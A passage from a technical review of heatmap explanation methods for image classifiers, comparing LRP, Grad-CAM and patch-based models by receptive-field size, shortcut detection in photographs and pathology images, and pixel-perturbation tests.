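| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| DeepLift | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |

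Surprisingly, another network's map did better than the tested network's own. Brendel and Bethge conclude that BagNets and ordinary networks rely on similar parts of the picture. This is probably right, but the test also favours maps whose detail matches the size of the blocks. LRP did poorly, but the test used only the epsilon rule, which can produce heatmaps with a lot of pixel-level noise for deep networks. A rule that gives smoother heatmaps might have done better.

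The BagNet rows suggest that region size affects both how closely a BagNet's scores resemble VGG-16's and how precisely its map locates the evidence. The 17-pixel BagNet's map was the best guide to VGG-16 of the three. The 33-pixel BagNet's scores correlate more strongly with VGG-16's (0.88 against 0.79), but its map was a worse guide, perhaps because its larger windows could not locate an 8-pixel block as precisely. The 9-pixel BagNet's map has the finest detail, but its scores correlate least with VGG-16's (0.70). The test was not designed to separate the two effects, so this is only one interpretation.

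### Brain scans

Pawlowski and Glocker (2019), in *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?*, extended BagNets to three dimensions and trained them to estimate a person's age or sex from a brain scan. They used scans of 652 healthy people aged 18 to 87, with 131 of them in the test set. One pixel corresponded to 1 mm, and the receptive fields were cubes with sides of 9, 17, 33 and 177 mm.

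| Receptive field | Average error for age | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | 5.53 years | 83.2% |
| 17 mm | 5.32 years | 84.0% |
| 33 mm | 4.98 years | 84.0% |
| 177 mm | 3.86 years | 80.9% |

The largest field reduced the error for age by 30% compared with the smallest, so the network was using evidence that does not fit into a 9 mm cube. There was no such gain for sex, where the best and worst accuracies differed by 4 of the 131 people, which is well within chance. Pawlowski and Glocker also found that the network with the larger field did better on the training data and may have been overfitting.

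The maps show each position's local prediction, as in a BagNet, rather than LRP relevance. Larger fields gave more spread-out maps than small ones, which gave localised maps, but the comparison uses only two people, a man of 20 and a woman of 80. It also doesn't separate blur from a change in the evidence used. The age maps probably changed partly because the model used different evidence. For sex, where accuracy hardly changed, the wider spread could come from blur, different evidence or both. The largest field was bigger than the scan sections used in training (128 by 160 by 160 mm), so a "local" prediction near the middle could depend on the entire section.

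These maps were not easy to interpret even with the smallest receptive fields. In the age maps, a few very high values dominated the average, and Pawlowski and Glocker found the local predictions less informative than those Brendel and Bethge had obtained for photographs.

They describe 177 pixels as the receptive field of a regular ResNet-50, but Araujo, Norris and Sim give 483. *This actually looks like that* (2024), which uses BagNets to compare parts of an image with learned examples, gives 427. The figures differ because they correspond to different versions of the network. By the recurrence from the first section, the receptive field of a standard ResNet-50 is 483 pixels if the stride of each stage is in a 1×1 convolution and 427 if it is in the 3×3 convolution that follows. It is 177 for a BagNet with all its 3×3 kernels restored, because BagNets shrink the grid less.

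### Patches of cell nuclei

Cutting the picture into patches is another way to limit the region. PatchNet, which Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues (2017), in *PatchNet*, designed for deciding between two classes, applies one small network to every patch. The network gives each patch a probability $Q$ of belonging to class 1, and the result for the image is the average over all $l$ patches:

$$P = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} Q(\text{patch}_j)$$

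The map consists of these patch probabilities, so it again uses no propagation rule. Smaller patches make the map finer but tend to reduce accuracy because they give the network less context.

Because PatchNet averages probabilities over patches, it has to find evidence in many of them to reach a confident answer, whereas an ordinary network can decide from one telling feature. If one of 100 patches is certain to be class 1 and the rest are undecided at 0.5, the average is only 0.505. Radhakrishnan and colleagues intended this, because a doctor may want to see all the signs of a disease and not just the most obvious one. But the averaging, as well as the patch size, makes a PatchNet map differ from an ordinary network's map.

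In *Machine Learning for Nuclear Mechano-Morphometric Biomarkers in Cancer Diagnosis*, Radhakrishnan, Damodaran and colleagues (2017) applied PatchNet to microscope images of cell nuclei. One task was to tell mouse connective-tissue cells from human ones, and the other was to tell those human cells from fibrocystic breast cells.

| Task | Patch width | PatchNet | Whole nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
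| Mouse or human cells | 11 pixels | 90.9% | 96.1% |
| Human connective tissue or breast cells | 17 pixels | 81.8% | 88.2% |

Accuracy on held-out images was 5 or 6 percentage points lower than that of a network that received the whole nucleus. The table doesn't compare 11-pixel with 17-pixel patches, because the researchers used each size for a different task. They chose the larger patches for the second task because it was harder and needed more context.

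The second task does, however, give a good indication that the evidence changed. The same study trained simpler classifiers on measurements of the nuclei. Without the measurements of shape, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 61.1%, but without those of texture it fell only to 82.1%. Shape was thus the most useful evidence for these classifiers, and a 17-pixel patch does not contain the outline of a nucleus. PatchNet still reached 81.8%, presumably by relying mostly on texture. Its map cannot be a sharper version of a map based on shape. (Some information about shape may survive the averaging. Radhakrishnan and colleagues warn that very small patches can lead the network to learn just the area of a structure.)

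They also checked the highlighted texture against known biology. In the human connective-tissue cells, they stained a protein that marks a region of densely packed DNA. The network misclassified most image patches containing the marker as breast cells, but correctly classified a large share of the patches without it. The network therefore treated densely packed DNA as one sign of the breast cells, which agrees with earlier research on cancer.

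PatchNet's accuracy on skin lesions is harder to interpret. With 21-pixel patches it classified 75.3% of the test pictures correctly, slightly more than the ordinary network VGG-11 with 74.2%. But 483 of the 600 test lesions were benign, so calling every lesion benign would have scored 80.5%. The maps are better evidence. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared them with features marked by experts, PatchNet reached an AUROC of 0.788 and Grad-CAM 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grad-CAM also highlighted bandages as signs of malignant lesions. Because the two maps came from different networks, this suggests that they differ in the evidence the networks used as well as in coarseness.

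Results from a more recent model suggest that using small patches does not have to reduce accuracy. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) divided chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 patches and averaged the patch scores before converting them into a probability, so one patch with strong evidence can decide the result. With the same underlying network and training data, the AUROC was 0.907 for patches and 0.908 for whole images. The brightest point of the patch model's map lay inside the area marked by radiologists in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the whole-image network.

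This comparison of accuracy is well controlled, but differences between the maps could come from either the network or the method of scoring regions, because both changed. The patch map is made of squares 64 pixels wide. Wienholt and colleagues smooth it by shifting the image and averaging the resulting maps, which takes 4,096 shifts in one-pixel steps. Averaging removes the block edges but doesn't add finer detail, because each score still describes a patch 64 pixels wide.

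### When positions no longer match the image

With windows and patches, each score describes a known set of pixels. Enlarging a Grad-CAM map assumes that each position in the last feature map describes the image area beneath it, and Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this assumption in *FAME*. For one position in a 7 by 7 feature map, their method changes the image in 500 small gradient steps that push the activation at that position towards zero. The pixels that change most are the ones the position depends on. After smoothing, the changes form a map that measures sensitivity, not relevance in the sense of LRP.

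When ResNet-101 was given a photograph of a bear, some positions in its feature map depended on a small area, such as the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. Three face-recognition networks of different depths showed a clearer pattern. In the shallowest network, each position in the top row of the feature map depended on a fairly fixed area close to it, while in the two deeper networks the same positions depended on the centre of the face.

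A Grad-CAM map of the deeper networks would therefore show some evidence in the wrong place, which is a different problem from blur or a change in the evidence. Geometry may explain some of the shift. The receptive field of a unit at the top edge extends into the padding above the picture, so as the field grows, the part inside the picture can only extend downwards. Training may also contribute, because these networks do not average over the positions of the feature map and can therefore learn to use each position differently.

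Zhang and Günther show this for only one photograph and one face in profile, so it is unclear how large the shift usually is. The networks also differed in their learned weights as well as their depth. Still, one clear example shows that the assumption behind the enlarged map can fail. LRP maps carried all the way to the pixels avoid the problem because relevance follows the network's connections instead of the grid's layout.

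### Region size in recent work with LRP

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained one classifier with several receptive-field or patch sizes and compared the LRP maps. Recent work has concentrated on propagation rules. *HiLRP* (2026), for example, covers transformers that merge each 2 by 2 group of neighbouring patches into one with depth. It divides the merged patch's relevance among the four using a rule based on positive weights. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) compares rules on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one picture, its new rule brought the most relevant pixels much closer to the object than the alpha-beta rule did for VGG-16 (average distance 0.012 against 0.058), but barely closer for ResNet-50 (0.020 against 0.022). The two networks have very different receptive fields, but they also differ in depth and skip connections, so the comparison does not isolate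 the effect of receptive-field size.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses LRP for a vision transformer that identifies birds and Grad-CAM for convolutional networks. The transformer's maps have a 28 by 28 grid of patches and are more concentrated on features such as the beak or wing colours than the Grad-CAM maps, which have a 14 by 14 grid. Some of this difference follows from the finer grid alone. The rest could come from the network or the method, since both differed.

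*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used gradient-based maps, not LRP, to compare two ResNets and a vision transformer trained with the same procedure. Only the transformer's maps had a visible grid, and their values often looked uniform within each 16-pixel patch.

*Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) varied the patch size for medical images and compared last-layer attention maps for the best size, 2 pixels, and the worst, 28 pixels. The transformer with small patches classified the example images correctly and had focused maps, while the one with large patches misclassified them and had nearly uniform maps. The difference in predictions shows that the classifiers had learned different things, but the squares in the coarser maps were also 14 times as wide as those in the finer maps. Averaging the finer maps over 28-pixel blocks before the comparison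 would have removed this difference in resolution, so any remaining contrast could not have been due to the size of the squares. The same averaging would work for LRP maps.

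## What maps of trained classifiers showed

Most people who draw a heatmap want to know what one trained classifier has learned. They usually can't change its receptive field, and unlike Bach and colleagues with their polygons, they don't know in advance where the evidence is. They can still compare the heatmaps of two classifiers, edit an image and draw a new heatmap, or check a heatmap against an expert's markings.

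### Sheep, boats and horses

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) compared a Fisher vector classifier with a convolutional network, CaffeNet, on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. The network was more accurate, as in Bach and colleagues' comparison. The Fisher vector heatmaps spread each local feature's relevance evenly over its window.

The network recognised sheep much better than the Fisher vector classifier, with an average precision of 74.0% against 49.6%. In two example pictures, the network's relevance lay mostly along the animals' outlines. The Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the wool, with some positive relevance on the grass and negative relevance on a human face. This difference roughly fits the region sizes, since the window of a local feature can hold a patch of wool but not the outline of a sheep. Resolution may also have contributed,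 because the network received smaller versions of the pictures, in which the texture of wool is harder to see.

The two classifiers' scores were closer for boats, at 77.2% for the network and 70.9% for the Fisher vector classifier. But the network's relevance was mostly on the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's was mostly on the water below it. The average maps for the class showed the same difference. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to do badly on boats out of the water, which is plausible, but they report no test with such pictures.

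The best-known result came from the horse pictures, on which the two classifiers were almost equally accurate (81.6% and 80.5%). In one picture, the network's relevance lay on the horse, but nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was in the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. Removing the tag changed the Fisher vector map completely but hardly changed the network's map. The picture was not an isolated case, since the average Fisher vector map for horses also had high relevance in that corner.

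This case is stronger than the other two because removing the tag was a small experiment, while the others relied on inspection alone. It does not show that deep networks are unaffected by such tags. The Fisher vector classifier was trained on the 2007 pictures, whereas the network was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, where tags may have been rarer on horse pictures. The tag may also have been hard to read at the network's lower resolution.

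### How much relevance falls outside the object

To go beyond single pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues measured how much each classifier used the surroundings of an object. PASCAL VOC provides a box around every object. If $P_{in}$ is the set of pixels inside the box and $P_{out}$ the set outside, the outside-inside relevance ratio is

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{out}|}\sum_{q\in P_{out}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{in}|}\sum_{p\in P_{in}} R_p}$$

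A ratio of 0 means there is no net relevance outside the box, and a ratio of 1 means that pixels outside have as much relevance on average as pixels inside. The boxes only approximate the shapes of the objects. For example, the box around an aeroplane climbing at an angle also contains a lot of sky, and relevance in that sky counts as relevance on the aeroplane.

| Class | Precision, Fisher vectors | Precision, network | Ratio, Fisher vectors | Ratio, network |
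|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.1% | 88.1% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 45.9% | 80.8% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 81.0% | 86.3% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Chair | 51.9% | 51.0% | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The Fisher vector ratio was higher than the network's in 12 of the 20 classes. Over all classes it averaged 0.43, against 0.30 for the network, but most of that gap came from boats, aeroplanes and birds, where water or sky is a good clue. Without these three classes, the averages were 0.36 and 0.33. The paper's general conclusion that Fisher vectors rely on context and deep networks on the object is therefore broader than these figures support.

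Blur must also account for some of the Fisher vector ratio, since a window that straddles the edge of the box spreads relevance from the object into the background. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated for a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels with a 200-pixel-square box well away from the border, assuming that all the evidence is spread evenly inside the box. With 36-pixel windows at every position, the triangle from the one-pixel example shifts relevance by an average of 12 pixels horizontally and 12 vertically, so about 12% of it ends up outside the box. Because the outside has 3.7 times as many pixels as the inside, the ratio is only about 0.04. A 300-pixel box would give about 0.08. If all the evidence lay exactly on the edge of the 200-pixel box, about half the relevance would end up outside and the ratio would reach 0.27.

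Blur could thus account for part of a small difference, such as the one for sheep, but hardly for the one for aeroplanes. It cannot be the only cause for boats, because even spreading the positive evidence from the box evenly over the whole picture would give a ratio of 1, not 1.08. For chairs, the network has the higher ratio despite its finer map, which fits the chandelier that Bach and colleagues found among its evidence for that class. A fairer comparison would have used a cut-off layer to give the network's maps the same granularity before computing the ratio.

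A more serious weakness of the ratio is that it can miss a classifier's reliance on a small part of the background. The Fisher vector classifier's figure for horses, 0.40, is slightly below its average, so nobody checking the table for suspicious classes would have picked out the one with the copyright tag. The tag covers a tiny part of a large background, so averaging dilutes its relevance. The sheep figure is also low because wool lies inside the box, even though the classifier ignored the animal's shape.

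Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared GoogleNet, CaffeNet and VGG CNN S on ImageNet. GoogleNet, the deepest and most accurate, had sparser maps and less relevance outside the boxes than the other two. In a picture of a scooter, for instance, GoogleNet reacted least of the three to the edge between dark trees and the sky. GoogleNet and VGG CNN S both have smaller first-layer kernels and strides than CaffeNet, so small kernels alone do not explain why GoogleNet's maps were so much sparser. The networks also differed in depth and layer types.

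### Tumour cells

Pathologists can mark which cells in an image are cancerous, which gives a much finer standard of comparison than a box. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) used such markings to examine networks that detect tumours in stained tissue. They trained a separate GoogLeNet for each of three tumour types on 200-by-200-pixel patches labelled as tumour or no tumour. The F1 score in the table combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

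| Tumour type | Patients | Patches | Share with tumour | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (skin) | 38 | 26,746 | 71.6% | 0.87 |
| Breast | 72 | 2,748 | 84.0% | 0.95 |
| Lung | 39 | 13,165 | 36.5% | 0.90 |

The maps were computed with the epsilon rule ($\varepsilon=1$) in the final, fully connected layer and the $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ rule in the convolutional layers. The second rule never reverses the sign of relevance, so any negative relevance in these maps originates in the final layer. The maps of neighbouring patches were joined into maps of larger tiles, and all were scaled by one common maximum.

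The relevance for "cancer" was concentrated on cell nuclei, especially on the nuclear membrane and the nucleoli, small bodies inside the nucleus. A pathologist marked 8,486 cells in five tiles for each tumour type. Hägele and colleagues averaged the positive relevance in a small circle around each cell and tested how well this average separated cancer cells from everything else. The networks' maps had clearly higher AUROCs than blank or random maps for all three tumour types.

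Melanoma had the weakest result, which led to a discovery about the network. Two of its five tiles contained lymphocytes, immune cells that had moved into the tumour, and these had received small amounts of positive relevance. Without the two tiles the AUROC rose to 0.94. A network can learn to treat lymphocytes as a sign of cancer if the two often occur together in its training patches, and the F1 score for whole patches would not reveal the mistake. (Leaving out the two tiles helps to locate the problem, but 0.94 is not a fair estimate of the network's performance.)

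The cell test assumes that a good classifier uses every cancer cell in a patch. An ordinary network can classify a patch using only a few, so a map that leaves some cancer cells blank could describe the network correctly and still score lower.

### Three faults built in on purpose

Hägele and colleagues then gave networks training data with known defects and looked for traces in the maps.

The first defect was that the labels in a set of 2,116 breast-tissue images, each 200 pixels wide, described only the cell in the centre, whatever else the image contained. A network trained on these images without shifting them concentrated its relevance on the centre, both in single maps and in the average over the test set. It did well on test images labelled in the same way, but sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere in a patch. A second network was trained on random crops of 120 by 120 pixels, which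 always contained the labelled cell but at varying positions. Its relevance was spread more evenly, and the AUROC improved by 5%, an improvement reported as a trend.

This comparison changed both the input window and the position of the labelled cell. The varying position is the more likely reason for the more even maps, since ignoring the rest of the patch is useful when the cell's position is fixed. But a smaller window also removes some of the surroundings, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

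For the second defect, the researchers painted a 5-by-5-pixel square into the top left corner of every cancer patch, in a colour close to the stain's. The square covered 25 of 40,000 pixels and was hardly visible in some images. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same defect, but its maps showed high relevance on the square instead of on the cells. The map of a single affected patch was enough to reveal the problem, which could not be seen from the accuracy alone.

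For the third defect, the researchers left necrosis, or dead tissue, out of the training data for melanoma. Necrosis is common in such slides but does not help to tell cancer from healthy tissue, so someone preparing the data might well discard it. The resulting network gave positive relevance to about half of the necrotic areas they examined, in five tiles. A network trained on the complete data distinguished the cancer correctly. Maps can reveal such a gap only if someone happens to map an image of the missing tissue and the network gets it wrong.

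Maps also reflected the share of cancer patches in each training batch, which is a training choice rather than a defect. When the researchers raised this share from 50% to 80%, the F1 score stayed similar, but negative relevance almost disappeared from the maps. The network found more of the cancer cells but also produced more false alarms.

### Patch, grid and pixel

Whether a map reveals such faults can depend on how fine it is. Hägele and colleagues drew three maps of one tissue image, which they had divided into nine patches. The coarsest showed only the network's probability for each patch, so its granularity was 200 pixels. The Grad-CAM map was finer, but only the LRP map showed individual cells.

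In GoogLeNet, neighbouring positions of the last feature map are 32 pixels apart, so the painted 5×5-pixel square would fill about 2% of one Grad-CAM cell. A bright corner in a Grad-CAM map might well make someone suspicious, but it would not show which 25 pixels were responsible. A map of patch probabilities would show only that the network's confidence was very high.

Hägele and colleagues also prefer fine maps for a practical reason: users can later average the pixel values over a nucleus, a cell or a whole region, but cannot recover detail missing from a coarse map. Stopping the backward pass at a hidden layer would give a coarser map directly, but cells of different sizes would need different layers. The researchers do not consider the advantage of fine maps unique to LRP, and expect any method with equally fine maps to reveal the same defects.

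Pathologists judge a cell partly by the surrounding tissue and by how cells lie in relation to one another. A relevance map gives each pixel a number, so even at the finest resolution it cannot show that two cells mattered because they were close together. A nucleus that is bright on the map may have counted because of its own shape or because of its neighbours. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their cell test measured relevance only on the cells, not on the tissue between them.

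### Searching thousands of maps for shortcuts

The copyright tag is an example of a shortcut, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of it. A person checking maps one by one can easily miss a shortcut, because many pictures do not contain it and their maps look fine. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) therefore sorts a large number of maps into groups. It computes the similarity of two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ as $\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, links each map to its most similar neighbours, and reduces the resulting network to a few coordinates per map. Maps that reflect the same way of deciding should then form a cluster, which a person inspects.

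Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well this works when data are scarce. In most of their datasets, a network had 800 training pictures. A shortcut matched the class in 98% of them, so only 8 pictures of each class broke the pattern. Delzer and Bender judged the networks by average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut, so a network relying entirely on the shortcut would score about 50%.

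| Task | Shortcut | Accuracy on similar data | Average over groups | After best correction | Correct SpRAy labels in the two rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% | 20% and 58% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 79.1% | No usable labels |
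| Cancer in tissue or not | Hospital's colour cast | 99.0% | 55.3% | 81.3% | 73% in one group, none in the other |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% | 83.9% | 76% and 63% |

(The follicle pictures were a real medical collection with a weaker and naturally occurring shortcut.)

SpRAy was reliable only for the artificial squares. In other cases it often found something other than the intended shortcut, such as the background colour of portraits or a black bar across a few tissue images. These may have been real but unplanned shortcuts, but no labels existed to check this. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers outlined the clusters by hand. They already knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same clusters.

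The choice of layer for measuring relevance had the largest effect on the result. Background brightness separated best at an intermediate layer, while the other shortcuts usually needed one of the last layers. Readable maps of the faces did not necessarily lead to useful clusters, and some unattractive maps of the squares produced nearly perfect ones. Clustering requires maps to be similar within a group and different between groups, whether or not a person can read them.

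The most successful of the five correction methods that Delzer and Bender compared did not use heatmaps. It alters a picture until the network's answer changes, asks a teacher whether the class has really changed, and adds the picture to the training data if it hasn't. This method came first in six of nine tests, with an unbiased network standing in for the human teacher. It did not improve results in one version of the cancer task, and the researchers could not find out why.

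### Training with a penalty on background relevance

Heatmaps can also be used during training. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) describes ISNet, a network whose training penalises LRP relevance outside the object. Training requires pictures with masks that mark the object, but the finished network needs no masks and runs as fast as an ordinary one.

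At each training step, the program computes an LRP map for every class, takes absolute values and divides them by the average inside the mask. It then summarises the background as a single number $r$, giving extra weight to the strongest pixels so that a large background with little relevance does not dilute a small bright spot, as it did with the horse tag in the outside-inside ratio. With the usual setting, the penalty is $\ln(1+r)$. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty, the ordinary classification error and a third term that keeps relevance inside the mask from vanishing or exploding.

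The penalty has to cover the maps of all classes. Suppose a triangle in the background always accompanies pugs, and the penalty applies only to the map for "pug". The network could then use the triangle to lower the scores of the other breeds, and "pug" would still get the highest score.

Bassi and colleagues tested ISNet by adding shapes to the backgrounds of training pictures, with a different shape for each class. They measured its F1 score on test pictures with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with the shapes swapped between classes.

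| Pictures | Network | Same shapes | No shapes | Swapped shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| Dogs | Penalty on Grad-CAM | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| Dogs | Penalty on gradient times input | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Dogs | Penalty on LRP (ISNet) | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| Chest X-rays | Penalty on Grad-CAM | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
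| Chest X-rays | Penalty on gradient times input | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.417 |
| Chest X-rays | Penalty on LRP (ISNet) | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The shapes made almost no difference to ISNet. Penalizing gradient times input worked equally well for the dog images with VGG-19, but not for the X-rays with the much deeper DenseNet-121. Bassi and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients in deep networks.

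ISNet also did better on X-rays from hospitals that had not contributed to the training data. For COVID-19, its F1 score was 0.773, compared with 0.546 for the ordinary network and 0.645 for a system that first isolates the lungs. For tuberculosis, it was 0.738, compared with 0.566 for the ordinary network. On tuberculosis images from the same sources as the training data, ISNet was slightly worse (0.974 against more than 0.985), as one would expect if the ordinary network was relying on a shortcut in those images.

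The method slows training, particularly with many classes, because each class needs its own map. It also protects only against shortcuts outside the mask. It would not have stopped a classifier from recognising sheep by their wool or from using a colour cast that covers the whole slide, because both are present inside the mask.

### When a map looks right

The penalty on Grad-CAM failed, as the network scored 0.100 when the shapes changed places, and its Grad-CAM maps alone would not have revealed the problem. According to Bassi and colleagues, such training can produce Grad-CAM maps with a clean background while the background still influences the answer. This may happen through the shift that Zhang and Günther observed in feature maps, which would let information from a corner reach the classifier through positions over the dog. The evidence for ISNet is its performance when the shapes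 disappeared or changed places. Its clean LRP maps are not independent evidence, because the training rewarded the network for producing them.

A map that highlights the object is therefore weaker evidence than one that highlights something unexpected. Researchers can test an unexpected bright spot by removing that part of the image, as with the copyright tag. When the relevance lies on the object, there seems to be nothing to check, but the classifier may be using only the object's texture, or something else that the map does not distinguish from it. A plausible map also does not prove that the model uses the highlighted pixels.

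*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether the highlighted tissue influences the model's prediction and whether a pathologist can make medical sense of it. The two can easily be confused when a map looks plausible. For example, a map might highlight a glandular pattern typical of aggressive prostate cancer, which would make sense to any pathologist, even though covering the pattern leaves the prediction unchanged. Only a few of the more than 100 pathology studies in the survey tested causal influence, medical concepts and agreement between hospitals together, and most researchers judged their maps by eye.

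Innani and colleagues recommend LRP, among other methods, for estimating how much each part of an image contributed, provided that researchers report the propagation rules and test the maps by altering pixels. A detailed method such as LRP can take hours for one whole slide, so many researchers use Grad-CAM or attention maps instead. Innani and colleagues also advise publishing at least one gradient-based map and one made by altering the input, and describing where the two differ. Agreement between Grad-CAM and LRP alone would be less convincing, because both work backwards through the same network and neither shows what happens when the tissue changes.

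## Tests of whether the highlighted pixels matter

If a classifier relied on the pixels that a heatmap highlights, altering them should lower its score. Removing the copyright tag from one horse picture tested this for a single spot. Pixel flipping applies the same test to many pictures, altering all pixels in order of relevance.

### Flipping the pixels of handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues introduced the test in 2015 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide. Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units each and recognised 99.2% of the digits. They gave ink the value 1 and blank paper the value −1. Blank pixels with the value 0 would have had no relevance under the basic rule.

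The test has four steps:

1. Compute the LRP map of a digit for one class.
2. Sort the pixels by relevance, for example with the highest first.
3. Multiply the first pixel's value by −1, which turns ink into paper or paper into ink, and record the new score.
4. Continue down the list, and average the resulting curves over all test digits of that kind (1,011 threes or 983 fours).

For a classifier that computes a weighted sum, the effect of flipping pixels can be calculated in advance. A pixel's relevance is $R_i = x_i w_i$, and flipping the pixel changes its term in the sum to $-x_i w_i$, so the score falls by exactly $2R_i$. In a deep network, each flip can also switch ReLUs on or off, which changes how much the remaining pixels matter. The test then measures how well a relevance map of the original picture predicts the effect of larger changes to that picture.

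The score for the correct digit fell sharply when Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels with the highest relevance, but very slowly when they flipped pixels with relevance near zero. When they flipped only blank pixels with high relevance, the score again fell fast and the threes turned into eights, because the gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8.

Negative relevance passed a similar test, in which Bach and colleagues computed heatmaps of threes for the class "8" and flipped the pixels that counted most against that class. Once enough pixels were flipped, the network classified the threes as eights. Turning fours into nines worked less well. The flips produced a noisy blob on a stick, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

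Bach and colleagues conclude that an object's outline is often a poor standard for judging a heatmap. The gaps in a 3 decide its classification, but a heatmap that highlights them would score badly if only relevance on the ink counted as correct. In photographs, the context around an object can also decide the classification.

They concede that digits favour their method slightly, since a network learns them well and probably uses much the same shapes as people. The experiment also compares parts of LRP maps with each other, not LRP with other methods. When pixel values are 1 and −1, the basic rule gives each pixel a relevance equal in magnitude to its gradient. A gradient map without signs would therefore pick out the same influential pixels, but it could not show which of them support the class and which count against it.

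### Replacing blocks of a photograph

A pixel in a colour photograph has no natural opposite. Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box would hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues therefore replaced whole blocks of pixels with random colours, a test called region perturbation.

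Let $x^{(0)}$ be the original picture and $x^{(k)}$ the picture after the $k$ most relevant blocks have new colours. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) after $L$ steps is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all pictures. A larger value is better. If a score of 10 falls to 6 and then to 5, the AOPC is $(0+4+5)/3 = 3$. An order of blocks that takes the score from 10 to 9 and then to 5 gives only $(0+1+5)/3 = 2$, because it found the more important block second.

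Samek and colleagues replaced 100 blocks of 9 by 9 pixels in each picture, or 15.7% of its area. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of the randomly chosen colours. They tested 5,040 pictures from ImageNet and the same number from each of two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the rule with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, although Samek and colleagues expect the two to perform similarly with tuned parameters. Deconvolution (Deconvnet) came second and clearly beat a random order of blocks. Gradient maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than the random order.

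The result for gradient maps arises partly because these maps measure sensitivity to tiny changes, whereas the test's random colours are a large change. The LRP maps also had smaller JPEG files, averaging 13 KB on ImageNet, compared with 18 KB for deconvolution and 22 KB for gradients. The smaller size shows only that the maps are less noisy, although Samek and colleagues treat it as a secondary sign of quality.

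AOPC depends on the classifier as well as the heatmap. On CIFAR-10, it rose as a network was trained. A comparison of two propagation rules therefore has to use the same network, pictures and blocks.

### How block size hides fine detail

If an experimenter ranks blocks by their total relevance, the distribution of relevance within a block does not affect the AOPC. Spreading each block's relevance evenly over its 81 pixels would give exactly the same score.

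Altering pixels in blocks can hide the advantage of a finer heatmap. Suppose a single pixel supplies the entire score. One map marks only that pixel, and another spreads the relevance evenly over the 9×9 block around it. If the experimenter alters 9×9 blocks aligned with that one, the first step reaches the pixel with either map. If the experimenter alters one pixel at a time, reaching it still takes one step with the fine map, but takes 41 steps on average with the coarse map, where 81 pixels are tied. Blocks 32 pixels wide, the spacing of a typical Grad-CAM grid, would also hide much of a fine map's advantage over Grad-CAM.

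Large blocks also hide noise, because positive and negative relevances cancel within a block, as they do below a cut-off layer. Values in unsigned gradient maps can't cancel, so block size may have contributed to LRP's lead.

Altering single pixels would avoid these problems, but covering 15.7% of the picture would take 8,100 steps instead of 100. It would also speckle the image, which could lower the score by itself. An isolated pixel has four edges with its surroundings, whereas a 9×9 block has 36 for its 81 pixels, or about 0.44 per pixel. The digit network was less vulnerable to speckle because Bach and colleagues had added random black and white specks to its training pictures.

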